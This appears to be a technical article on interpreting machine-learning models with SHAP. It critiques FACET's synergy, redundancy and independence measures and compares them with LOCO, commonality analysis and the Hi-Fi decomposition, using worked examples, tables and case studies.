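Redundancy can therefore differ between the two directions only if synergy does too. This is hard to reconcile with BCG X's *Getting started* guide, which describes redundancy as "naturally asymmetric". In its example, a model of house prices, house size conveys most of what the number of bedrooms does, but the reverse is less true. According to the guide, the number of bedrooms is therefore more redundant, and house size is more important.

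If the model is additive and uses marginal filling, both synergies are zero and the two redundancies are equal, even if one feature has a much larger effect than the other. Suppose ten hours of study add twelve exam points instead of four, while homework still adds four. The SHAP values for study become ±6, but the cosine stays at 1/2 and redundancy stays at 25% in both directions.

The two features' redundancy values do differ when they are scaled by importance, as in BCG X's option of reporting values in absolute terms. Measured by the root mean square of the SHAP values, study now has 75% of the importance and homework 25%. Multiplying each by a redundancy of 25% gives 18.75% for study and 6.25% for homework. This difference comes entirely from importance, and it gives the more important feature the larger figure, whereas in the house example the less important feature should have the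 larger figure.

Adding an interaction doesn't fix the problem in the house example either, at least if size and bedrooms are the only features. FACET's corrected interaction vector is perpendicular to both main effects. In a two-feature model, each SHAP vector is a main effect plus the original interaction vector, and projecting either one onto the corrected vector gives the corrected vector. Both features therefore have the same synergy vector. It makes up a smaller share of the longer SHAP vector, so the more important feature has lower synergy and, by the identity above, higher redundancy.

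For example, suppose the squared length per observation is 5 for house size, 2 for bedrooms and 1 for their common synergy vector. Synergy is then 20% for size and 50% for bedrooms. If $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.5, redundancy is 40% for size and 25% for bedrooms, which reverses the guide's ranking.

With more features, the other interactions in each SHAP vector can break this pattern, but the identity still holds for any single model. In BCG X's diabetes model, LDL and total cholesterol are equally redundant with each other, at 38% in each direction, but the two redundancies between LTG and TCH (the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL) differ. LTG's synergy with every other feature is at most 1%, so the difference must come from TCH's synergy with LTG, and LTG must have the higher redundancy. LTG is also among the most important features in the model.

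### A definition that is one-sided

The guide's intuition about houses is reasonable but needs a different definition. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) measures the influence of feature $i$ when $j$ is already present. It takes the Shapley average of what $i$ adds, but only over sets that contain $j$, and calls $i$ directionally redundant with respect to $j$ if the result is zero. With two features, $i$ is redundant if adding it to $j$ changes nothing. If price depends only on size, and the number of bedrooms is a rough guide to size, then bedrooms are redundant given size under conditional filling, but size isn't redundant given bedrooms.

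In their example, a neural network classified the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. When "worst" was present, "surprisingly" had no influence on the prediction, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. "Worst" and "awful" each removed the other's influence, which makes them mutually redundant.

Masoomi and colleagues tested the definition by masking features in seven datasets. The clearest result came from images of handwritten digits, where masking the directionally redundant features, 78% of the total, left accuracy at 100%, while masking the other 22% cut it to 13%. In a gene-expression dataset, only 1.5% of the features were redundant, so the 99.5% accuracy after masking them is much weaker evidence.

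### Perfect copies with no redundancy

A more serious difficulty than the symmetry is that redundancy can be zero when the features are identical. Let $x_1$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let the model be

$$f = x_1 + x_2^2.$$

With marginal filling, the joint effect of an additive model is zero, and each feature's SHAP value is its own term minus that term's average, so $\phi_1 = x_1$ and $\phi_2 = x_2^2 - 1$. Since $x_2 = x_1$, the average of $\phi_1\phi_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^3] - \mathbb{E}[x_1] = 0$. The SHAP vectors are therefore at right angles, and both features have 0% redundancy and 100% independence.

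The same thing happens in a dataset of five observations, where both features take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The SHAP values of $x_1$ are the same five numbers, and those of $x_2$ are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. Their products are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4, which sum to zero.

Yet either feature could replace the other completely, because $x_1 + x_1^2$ and $x_2 + x_2^2$ both give the same predictions as the original model. Many other formulas do too, each with its own redundancy.

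| Model | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2^2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2^2 - 1$ | 0% |
| $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$ | $x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1^2 - 1)$ | $\tfrac12(x_2^2 - 1)$ | 33% |
| $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_1^2) + \tfrac12(x_2 + x_2^2)$ | $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_1^2 - 1)$ | $\tfrac12(x_2 + x_2^2 - 1)$ | 100% |

No dataset in which the two features are always equal could distinguish these models, so the redundancy value depends on how much the fitting procedure happened to make the model rely on each feature.

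For an additive model with two features and marginal filling, redundancy is the $R^2$ from regressing one feature's contribution on the other's. This regression uses the other feature only through the function the model already applies to it. A refitted model could apply any function to that feature, so it could recover at least as much of the missing contribution, and sometimes all of it. I therefore read redundancy in such a model as a lower bound on how much of one feature's contribution the other could supply.

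BCG X's reference page states that at a redundancy of 1 either feature can replace the other without loss of predictive power, and that at 0 the two contribute "fully independently of each other". The first claim is correct for these additive models, because when two features' SHAP vectors are multiples of each other, either feature can supply both contributions. The second claim is correct for the contributions, but the features themselves can still share information.

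BCG X's *Water Drilling Incident Classification with Facet* shows a milder version of the problem. The tutorial's artificial dataset of 500 drilling operations includes both the rate of penetration and its inverse. The model consists of decision trees, which split the data at thresholds, and any threshold on the rate corresponds to one on its inverse, so the trees could use either feature equally well. Yet the redundancy was only about 85% in both directions. BCG X attributes the high figure to the features being substitutes, drops the inverse and refits the model. Dropping it is sensible, but the missing 15% reflects how this model used the two features, and doesn't mean that either contains information the other lacks.

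### Contributions that offset each other

Redundancy depends on the squared cosine, so contributions that point in opposite directions also count as redundant. For example, $x_1 - x_2$ has the same redundancy as $x_1 + x_2$. This matters when an analyst wants to drop a feature.

Suppose a credit score depends on income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. In Chen and colleagues' formula for linear models with marginal filling, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Redundancy is therefore 0.9² = 81% in each direction for both $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$. Removing debt and refitting the model on income alone loses the part of debt that is not predictable from income, which contributes a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76 in both models. But the variance of the predictions is 23.8 for the sum and only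 2.2 for the difference, where the two terms mostly cancel. Dropping debt therefore loses 3% of the variance in the first model and 35% in the second.

An 81% redundancy means that income can supply 81% of debt's own contribution, measured by variance. It doesn't mean that removing debt would barely change the predictions. The two models differ in the sign of $\langle \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \mathbf{a}_{ji} \rangle$, which squaring removes, so anyone who uses redundancy to select features should check the sign before squaring.

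### Describing a model and replacing a feature

A defender of the split can reply that it correctly describes how a particular model uses its features, even when they are exact copies. The model $x_1 + x_2^2$ is linear in one copy and quadratic in the other, so a data-feed fault that corrupts only $x_2$ affects only the quadratic term. Someone debugging the model needs to know this, and a report that the features are interchangeable would mislead them.

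Chen and colleagues found that this kind of description has practical value. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with rankings from marginal filling than with rankings from conditional filling, which can give credit to features that the model does not use.

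I find the reply convincing, but it includes the concession that redundancy does not measure whether one feature could substitute for another. Substitution involves refitting, which produces a different model with different SHAP vectors. BCG X recommends using redundancy to reduce clusters of similar features to a subset. Redundancy can suggest candidates for removal when it is high, but a low value is not a reason to keep both features.

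Conditional filling, by contrast, splits the credit between the copies. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that if a table contains $m$ equivalent encodings of the same information and the classifier uses only one, conditional SHAP values give each encoding $1/m$ of the credit. The paper counts this as a failure because the credit depends on how many encodings the table includes, but it is an advantage for judging whether one feature can substitute for another. In the copied-feature example, each feature gets $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_1^2 - 1)$, and after FACET's correction their redundancy is 100%.

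Another option is to measure replaceability directly. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) calls a feature redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are known, and points out that such a feature can still have a positive Shapley value. In its example, $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_3$ is $x_2$ plus noise, and the target is $x_3$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The features' Shapley values for explained variance are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ add nothing once $x_3$ is known.

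Zheng and Raskutti replace the Shapley average with the smallest amount a feature adds across all orders, which is 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$. This identifies the redundant features as long as a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. Exclusive-or violates this condition. Neither input helps alone, so the smallest amount is 0 for both, even though the prediction needs both.

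### Independence values and statistical independence

Statistical independence between two features is a property of the data, while the independence value describes one feature's contribution to a model's predictions. Neither implies the other. The inputs of exclusive-or can be statistically independent, but their synergy is 100%, so their independence values are 0%. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies in the model $x_1 + x_2^2$, their independence values are 100%, although the features are completely dependent.

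If the features in a two-feature model are statistically independent, removing the synergy vectors leaves only the main effects, which are uncorrelated, so redundancy is zero. Redundancy in such a model is therefore a sign of dependence if it exceeds the level expected by chance. In a sample of $m$ observations, two unrelated contributions have an average squared correlation of about $1/m$, or 0.2% for 500 observations.

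## What the geometric split reports on constructed and real data

The 2021 paper by Ittner and colleagues contains one experiment, on data built so that the right answer is known in advance. There are 1,000 observations of five features. The third feature is a copy of the second, and the model is

$$f = \sin(2\pi x_1)\,\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{x_2 + x_3}{2}\right) + x_4 + x_5.$$

The formula contains all three relations. The feature $x_1$ multiplies a signal that $x_2$ and $x_3$ carry in duplicate, while $x_4$ and $x_5$ each add an amount of their own. Ittner and colleagues calculated exact SHAP values, corrected the interaction vectors for redundancy and obtained these shares:

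| Feature | Compared with | Synergy | Redundancy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 |
| $x_2$ | $x_3$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $x_4$ or $x_5$ | any other feature | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

They present the experiment as showing that the three values are useful, and the table does match the relations they built in. Only the 0.79 entry has no obvious target. Since $x_2$ affects the prediction only through a product with $x_1$, a reader might have expected 1.00 there too. The remaining 0.21 has to be independence, because $x_1$ has no autonomous contribution for $x_2$ to duplicate. This is not necessarily an error, since a product can also contain main effects, but the construction does not determine what the figure should be.

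Because the redundancy between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1.00, their synergy must be 0, although the two features do interact in the formula. Raising either one from 0 to 0.5 while the other stays at 0 changes the second sine from 0 to 1, but raising both returns it to 0. The data contain no example of this because the two features are always equal. The split therefore describes the data correctly but misses an interaction in the function.

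As with the earlier copied features, the value of 1.00 depends on how the formula is written. With marginal filling, replacing $(x_2 + x_3)/2$ with $x_2$ would leave all 1,000 predictions unchanged but reduce the redundancy to 0.

A test with a hand-built answer can expose faults in the method or the code. This one would have done so if the exact copy had scored 0, or if the two additive features had scored high on synergy. It can't show that intermediate values such as 40% mean what they appear to mean, because the formula contains only extreme relations. It also can't show how the split behaves when features are partly correlated, or when a learning algorithm has to estimate the function from noisy data.

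### A fitted model with a known answer

The drilling example in BCG X's *Introduction to FACET* is a harder test, because it uses a fitted model and includes the code that generated the data. In that code, the log-odds of an incident include a term equal to 8 times the product of weight on the drill bit and rotation speed. The two features are independent of each other and have mean zero before BCG X converts them to realistic units, and neither appears anywhere else in the formula. If the fitted model matched the true log-odds exactly, the two features' synergy would be 100% in both directions.

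BCG X fitted LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Synergy was 81% for rotation speed with weight and 70% for weight with rotation speed. The split found the interaction, but the formula treats the two features identically, so nothing in it accounts for the 11-point gap. An analyst who applied BCG X's explanation of asymmetry would wrongly conclude that weight brings more information than rotation speed.

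The results for redundancy are less reassuring. The code generates hole diameter by adding a little noise to depth, so depth accounts for 99.8% of its variance. Only depth enters the formula for incidents. Yet the redundancy of hole diameter with depth was 51%, and the model gave hole diameter slightly more importance than depth (10.4% against 9.0%). Depth could replace everything hole diameter contributes, so the 51% does not mean that half of that contribution is irreplaceable.

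BCG X attributes the 51% redundancy to drillers using thinner bits as they go deeper, but in the generated data, holes get wider with depth. Redundancy has no sign, so the figure doesn't show whether holes get narrower or wider.

### The diabetes example

FACET's main example with real data is the diabetes model from BCG X's *Getting started* guide. The model is a forest of 200 trees, and its ten features are age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements.

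BCG X interprets the 38% redundancy between LDL and total cholesterol as the share of LDL's information that total cholesterol duplicates. The drilling data show that the true share could be much larger.

TCH has a redundancy of 22–32% with HDL and with LTG. HDL and LTG are not similarly redundant with each other, so BCG X concludes that TCH shares different information with each. This is plausible for HDL, because TCH is the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL.

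BCG X advises against interpreting LDL without LTG because LDL has 27% synergy with LTG. It describes LTG as strongly autonomous because LTG has almost no synergy with any other feature. The guide labels LTG as the level of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, but it is probably a measure of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The label doesn't affect the calculation, but a doctor would interpret an interaction between two blood fats very differently from one between a blood fat and a drug.

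### From redundancy to a feature to drop

FACET can cluster features by their redundancy. It first calculates a single, symmetric redundancy value for each pair and subtracts it from 1 to get a distance. LDL and total cholesterol have 38% redundancy, so they are 0.62 apart. FACET joins the closest pair first, then keeps joining the closest remaining features or clusters. It draws the result as a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which the most redundant features join earliest.

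The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members, a rule called single linkage. This rule can group features that have little in common. Suppose TCH has a redundancy of 30% with HDL and 25% with LTG, while HDL and LTG have a redundancy of 5% with each other. TCH and HDL join at a distance of 0.70. LTG then joins them at 0.75, its distance from TCH, even though its distance from HDL is 0.95. An analyst who kept only LTG from this cluster would lose most of what HDL contributes, so the original matrix is worth checking before reducing a cluster to one feature.

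In the diabetes dendrogram, LDL and total cholesterol form one cluster, and HDL and TCH form another. BCG X suggests exploring the removal of TCH and of either LDL or total cholesterol. The guide stops at the suggestion. To test it, an analyst would

1. refit the model without TCH, without LDL, without total cholesterol, and without each of the two proposed combinations;
2. tune each model in the same way as the original;
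3. compare their accuracy on the same held-out patients.

For a single feature, this is the LOCO measure. Testing the combinations matters because two features can each be dispensable only while the other is present. The choice between LDL and total cholesterol also needs a direct test, because LDL has synergy with LTG, and the redundancy between LDL and total cholesterol doesn't show whether total cholesterol could replace LDL in that synergy.

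In the drilling tutorial, BCG X did refit that model without the inverse of the rate of penetration. The tutorial does not report the refitted model's accuracy, although the search for the best model would have calculated it. The original model's accuracy was 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points across the test sets, so an analyst could easily miss a loss of a point or so without comparing the two models on each test set.

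Masking a feature, as Masoomi and colleagues did, tests whether the existing model depends on it, while refitting tests whether a new model would. For example, if a model averages the readings of two identical thermometers, masking one could spoil its predictions, but a model refitted to the other would lose nothing.

Another reason BCG X removed the inverse rate is that FACET can simulate a change in one feature while the others keep their observed values, and changing the rate without its inverse would create impossible drilling operations. Whether such a simulation is realistic depends on the dependence between the features, and features with low redundancy can still be dependent. Hole diameter and depth have a redundancy of only 51%, but they are nearly identical in the data, so changing one without the other would be just as unrealistic.

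BCG, BCG X's parent consultancy, also reports that a biopharmaceutical company used the FACET library because it wanted to produce more of a drug. The company used it to find the production parameters with the largest effect, examine how they were related and simulate better settings. This is a marketing account, so it is weak evidence that the synergy and redundancy values were accurate.

### Relative, absolute and symmetric values

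By default, FACET reports relative values, so a feature with little importance can have very high synergy or redundancy. Absolute values take importance into account. In the drilling model, the 51% redundancy of hole diameter becomes about 5% of total importance (51% of 10.4%), while the rate of penetration's 85% redundancy with its inverse becomes about 16%. Relative values are more useful for understanding one feature, and absolute values for deciding which pairs to examine first.

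Computing synergy and redundancy requires SHAP interaction values. When these are unavailable, FACET offers a measure called association, which uses only the SHAP values. According to BCG X's reference page, association is an upper bound for redundancy and can be inflated by synergy. The natural formula is the squared cosine of the angle between two SHAP vectors, without first removing synergy. In the worked example $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, this formula gives an association of 4%, although redundancy is zero.

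With that formula, however, association is not always an upper bound. Suppose two features have the same synergy vector and opposite autonomy vectors, all of equal length. Their SHAP vectors can be written as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with synergy first and autonomy second. These are at right angles, so association is 0, yet half of each feature's contribution is redundant because the autonomy vectors are opposites. Association can therefore be low despite redundancy when the features' separate contributions offset each other.

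### Stability across refits

A single synergy or redundancy matrix describes one fitted model. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the training data can switch which one the model relies on. This changes the SHAP vectors, even though the predictions may barely change. If the features are identical, the algorithm could produce any of the three equivalent formulas in the earlier table, so the redundancy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

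Version 1.1 of FACET let users see this. According to BCG X's release notes, it calculated synergy, redundancy and association separately for each model trained during cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. It reported the mean and could also provide the standard deviation as an indication of confidence. The mean can be misleading on its own. If half the models had a redundancy of 0% and half had 100%, the mean of 50% would describe none of them, but the standard deviation of 50 points would show how widely they varied.

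Version 2.0 inspects one model in a single pass, which BCG X says is up to 50 times faster in many applications. The saving comes from inspecting fewer models. The diabetes example, for instance, uses ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which train 50 models for each configuration. But with only one model, a user cannot see how much the results vary between fits, or tell whether a redundancy of 38% would be 35% or 10% after another fit.

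Users can still measure the spread themselves by refitting the model to resampled data, inspecting each refitted model and comparing the matrices. This has been easier since version 2.1, when FACET became able to inspect models trained directly in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The spread from version 1.1 probably understated how much the results would vary across new datasets, because in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets from the same round share three quarters of their observations.

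Feature importance rankings can stay stable across training runs while redundancy changes, because redundancy depends on the angle between two features' contributions, and that angle can change while their average sizes stay the same. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* retrained a neural network with 20 random seeds on a synthetic dataset about staff leaving their jobs. The rankings of the top 20 features had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs, and the top seven features were the same in all 20 runs. This is good evidence that the ranking was stable across seeds, but it doesn't show whether redundancy was.

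Another response is to interpret features together when the data barely distinguish them. *Development of an interpretable machine-learning model to predict insufficient functional improvement*, a study of aquatic therapy after stroke, notes that correlated predictors can swap ranks or split credit between them. The researchers therefore interpreted SHAP results for groups of related predictors. In the diabetes model, this would mean reporting one combined contribution for LDL and total cholesterol. Moving credit from one to the other doesn't change their sum, so the sum should vary less between refits than either feature's share.

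## Explained variance and the net balance of synergy and redundancy

The S-R-I split describes how one fitted model uses its features. A different approach measures how well each set of features could predict the target at best, which depends only on the data.

The explained variance of a set of features $S$ is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big),$$

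where $Y$ is the target. The best prediction under squared error is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, the average target among observations with the same values of the features in $S$. So $v(S)$ is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the mean squared error. With no features it is zero, and adding a feature can never lower it, because the best predictor can ignore a useless feature.

In these terms, a feature's LOCO is the explained variance of the full set of features minus that of the set without it. Net cooperation compares a pair with its members:

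$$\Psi_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}).$$

A positive value means net synergy and a negative value means net redundancy. König and colleagues call this quantity the cooperative impact. *Investigating High-Order Behaviors in Multivariate Cardiovascular Interactions* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2025) uses the same whole-minus-sum difference to measure synergy. With only two features, a feature's LOCO is its standalone explained variance plus this difference.

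In the exam example, the best prediction from homework alone is either 7 points or 1, always 3 away from the overall mean of 4, so homework has an explained variance of 9. Ten hours of study also explains 9. Together the two features determine the score exactly, so they explain its full variance of 12. Net cooperation is 12 − 9 − 9 = −6, and each feature's LOCO is 12 − 9 = 3.

This approach also resolves the case of the perfect copies, where the S-R-I split can give a redundancy of 0%. When $x_2$ equals $x_1$ and the target is $x_1 + x_2^2$, either copy alone explains the full variance of 3, and so do both together. Net cooperation is therefore −3, the lowest possible value, and both LOCO scores are zero.

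Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) explain in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) scores suit feature selection, where one copy of a signal is enough, but not a search for the measurements that carry the signal, because they count any shared signal as redundancy.

### Commonality analysis

Social scientists were dividing explained variance in this way decades before SHAP. Commonality analysis, which dates from the 1960s, splits the $R^2$ of a linear regression into a unique part for each feature and a common part for each group of features. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) quotes a 1979 argument by Seibold and McPhee that researchers need to know how much variance the features share with the outcome, alone and in every combination, as well as whether a relationship exists.

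With two features there are three parts. If the target has variance 1, and $v$ refers to the best linear prediction, they are

$$\text{unique}_1 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}), \qquad \text{unique}_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}),$$
$$\text{common} = v(\{1\}) + v(\{2\}) - v(\{1,2\}).$$

The unique parts are the LOCO scores, and the common part is net cooperation with its sign reversed. There are seven parts with three features and 31 with five, so the results soon become hard to read.

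Suppose the target has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$ and 0.4 with $x_2$, and all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Alone, the features explain 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance. If $r$ is the correlation between the two features, the regression on both gives

$$R^2 = \frac{0.6^2 + 0.4^2 - 2(0.6)(0.4)\,r}{1 - r^2}.$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is 0.28/0.75 = 0.373. The unique part of $x_1$ is 0.373 − 0.16 = 0.213, the unique part of $x_2$ is 0.373 − 0.36 = 0.013, and the common part is 0.147. The feature $x_1$ also explains most of the variance that $x_2$ explains on its own.

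| Correlation between features | $R^2$ | Unique to $x_1$ | Unique to $x_2$ | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.730 | 0.570 | 0.370 | −0.210 |
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.213 | 0.013 | 0.147 |
| 0.667 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.923 | 0.520 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.656 | 0.496 | 0.296 | −0.136 |

Redundancy peaks when the correlation between the features is 0.667, where $x_2$ adds nothing to what $x_1$ explains, and shrinks as the correlation rises further. At 0.923 the features together explain exactly as much as two uncorrelated features would. At 0.95 the common part is negative, so net cooperation is +0.136.

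### Suppression

The common part can be negative because it is a difference between explained variances, not a share of variance. It is negative whenever two features explain more variance together than the sum of what they explain separately. In linear regression this is called suppression. One feature removes irrelevant variation from another, which makes the other a better predictor.

The sum and difference of the two features show how this happens. Because the features have equal variances, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are uncorrelated, so the shares of the target's variance that they explain add up to $R^2$. When the correlation between the features is 0.5, the sum explains 33.3% and the difference 4%. When it is 0.95, the sum explains 25.6% and the difference 40%.

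The difference between the features matters more at a correlation of 0.95 because the features are nearly the same. Its covariance with the target is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at any correlation $r$ between the features, but its variance, $2 - 2r$, falls from 1 at $r = 0.5$ to 0.1 at $r = 0.95$. Its correlation with the target therefore rises. The difference is hard to detect from either feature alone because each consists mostly of what they have in common.

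The regression coefficients show the subtraction. At 0.95 they are 2.26 for $x_1$ and −1.74 for $x_2$, although $x_2$ correlates positively with the target. Nathans and her co-authors recommend looking for suppressors by comparing a feature's coefficient with its correlation with the target. The clearest sign is a large coefficient on a feature that is almost uncorrelated with the target.

König and colleagues construct such a case with exam scores. Homework adds four points to a student's score and a review session adds two, whether or not the student does the other. Half the students do each, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session, so only an eighth do both and an eighth do neither. Attendees and non-attendees both average 3 points, so attendance alone explains none of the variance. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25, and the two together explain 3. Net cooperation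 is therefore +0.75, even though the features don't interact.

In the wine data, for example, König and colleagues found positive net cooperation between residual sugar and density. Sugar makes wine denser, so the two features rise together, but they have opposite effects on quality. These effects partly cancel unless the model has both features.

Whether two strongly correlated features are redundant therefore depends on whether the small difference between them helps to predict the target. When it does, the resulting synergy is sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose, in the example with a correlation of 0.95, that the instruments add independent noise to each feature, with 5% of the feature's original variance. This doubles the variance of the difference, from 0.1 to 0.2, and halves the target variance that the difference explains. $R^2$ falls from 0.656 to 0.45, and net cooperation falls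 from +0.136 to −0.045, so the pair goes from net synergy to net redundancy.

Interactions also produce positive net cooperation. For the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with independent features, each feature alone explains a variance of 1 and both together explain 3, so net cooperation is +1. A positive value doesn't show whether the synergy comes from an interaction or from suppression. König and colleagues developed their method to separate these two causes.

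### Hi-Fi

With many features, what one of them adds depends on which others are already in the model. Ordinary LOCO considers only the case where all the others are present. Hi-Fi, short for high-order interactions for feature importance, also considers the cases in between. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, write $L_z$ for the reduction in squared error when feature $x$ joins a set $z$ of other features. They look for the sets that make this reduction smallest and largest, and define three parts:

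$$U = \min_z L_z, \qquad R = L_\emptyset - \min_z L_z, \qquad S = \max_z L_z - L_\emptyset.$$

Here $L_\emptyset$ is what the feature explains alone. The unique part $U$ is the least it adds, whichever other features are included. The redundant part $R$ is how much of $L_\emptyset$ other features can account for instead, and the synergistic part $S$ is how much they can raise the feature's contribution above $L_\emptyset$. $U$, $R$ and $S$ add up to the feature's largest LOCO value.

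When a feature has only one possible partner, $L_z$ has two values, $v(\{1\})$ without the partner and $v(\{1\}) + \Psi_{12}$ with it. If the net cooperation $\Psi_{12}$ is positive, the standalone value is the smaller one, so $R = 0$ and $S = \Psi_{12}$. If it is negative, the standalone value is the larger one, so $S = 0$ and $R = -\Psi_{12}$. Hi-Fi can therefore find synergy or redundancy between the two features, but not both.

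In the regression example with a correlation of 0.5, each feature has a redundancy of 0.147 and no synergy, and the unique parts are 0.213 and 0.013. At a correlation of 0.95, each has a synergy of 0.136 and no redundancy, and the unique parts are the full standalone values, 0.36 and 0.16. The parts are not shares of $R^2$. At 0.95, each feature's total includes the whole synergy, so the two totals, 0.496 and 0.296, add up to more than the 0.656 that the features explain together.

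The net balance can hide synergy and redundancy that cancel each other. Suppose two sensors both transmit a reading $a$, and each also transmits a reading of its own, $b_1$ or $b_2$. All three readings are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $a + b_1b_2$. Everything a sensor transmits counts as one feature. Each sensor alone explains a variance of 1, through $a$, and both together explain 2. Net cooperation is therefore zero, and Hi-Fi gives each sensor a unique part of 1 with no synergy or redundancy, even though $a$ is available from either sensor and $b_1b_2$ requires both.

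A version of Hi-Fi based on information theory replaces explained variance with mutual information, which measures in bits how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the target. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) prove in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that this version has the same restriction. They also prove that it lies at one end of a range of possible splits, where redundancy and synergy are smallest and the unique parts are largest.

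Measuring explained variance instead of mutual information can change the sign of the balance. For normally distributed variables with the same target correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, Van Santen and colleagues find net synergy in mutual information when the features' correlation is below 0.14 or above 0.90. With explained variance, the limits are 0 and 0.923. When the features are uncorrelated, $x_1$ explains 36% of the target's variance whether or not $x_2$ is in the model. But $x_2$ explains 16%, so $x_1$ explains 43% of the remaining 84%, and for normal variables mutual information depends on that proportion. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues regard this as a distortion and prefer variance, which makes the effects of independent features in a linear model add up. They acknowledge that using variance loses some of the formal rigour of information theory.

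### What Hi-Fi found that LOCO missed

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues first tried the method on a constructed problem with seven features. The target is

$$Y = a_1 + b_1 + c + d_1d_2 + \text{noise},$$

but the model doesn't get $a_1$ or $b_1$. It gets $a_2$ and $a_3$, which have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with $a_1$, and $b_2$ and $b_3$, which have the same correlations with $b_1$. The two pairs differ only in that $a_2$ and $a_3$ have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, while $b_2$ and $b_3$ have one of +0.5. The remaining features are $c$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, all independent. If every variable except the noise has variance 1, the definitions give these exact values:

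| Feature | Alone | LOCO | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| $a_3$ | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.313 |
| $b_2$ | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $b_3$ | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $d_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers estimated the parts from simulated data, using a regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, and found the same pattern. The LOCO score of $b_3$ is close to zero, and $c$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ all have the same score, although $c$ is useful alone and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are useful only together. The standalone scores don't reveal the synergy in either of the pairs that have it. Hi-Fi labels both pairs synergistic, although the synergy comes from suppression in $a_2$ and $a_3$ and from an interaction in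 $d_1$ and $d_2$. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues point out that the synergy of $a_2$ and $a_3$ would vanish if the two were independent.

Because no feature in this problem has both redundancy and synergy, the standalone score and LOCO together would have been enough to identify every relation. The second, harder test was to distinguish protons from pions (a lighter particle) among 4,752,682 simulated particles, using six detector signals: velocity, momentum, scattering angle, the number of photoelectrons, and the responses of an inner and an outer detector.

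LOCO scores were high for velocity and momentum, but they understated the importance of the scattering angle and the two detector responses, which are informative but largely redundant with velocity and momentum. With Hi-Fi, velocity had a large unique part, synergy with momentum and redundancy with the scattering angle. Momentum had only a small unique part and mattered mainly through its synergy with velocity. It was also redundant with the angle and the inner detector. The number of photoelectrons was almost irrelevant by every measure.

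The synergy has a physical explanation, which makes this result more convincing than a ranking alone. Velocity and momentum together determine a particle's mass, which distinguishes a proton from a pion. Velocity alone is not enough, because a particle at 95% of the speed of light could be a proton with a momentum of about 3 GeV/c or a pion with about 0.45 GeV/c. The search over sets also shows that velocity is synergistic with one feature and redundant with another, whereas the difference between its LOCO and standalone scores would give only the net balance of the two effects.

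The search takes more computation as the number of features grows. Each feature has 32 possible sets of partners when there are six features in total, and more than two billion when there are 32. Hi-Fi therefore normally uses a greedy search, which adds the most helpful remaining partner at each step and stops when the change is no larger than chance would produce. The researchers estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the candidate partner's values and repeating the calculation. On their own datasets, the greedy search gave the same results as trying every set.

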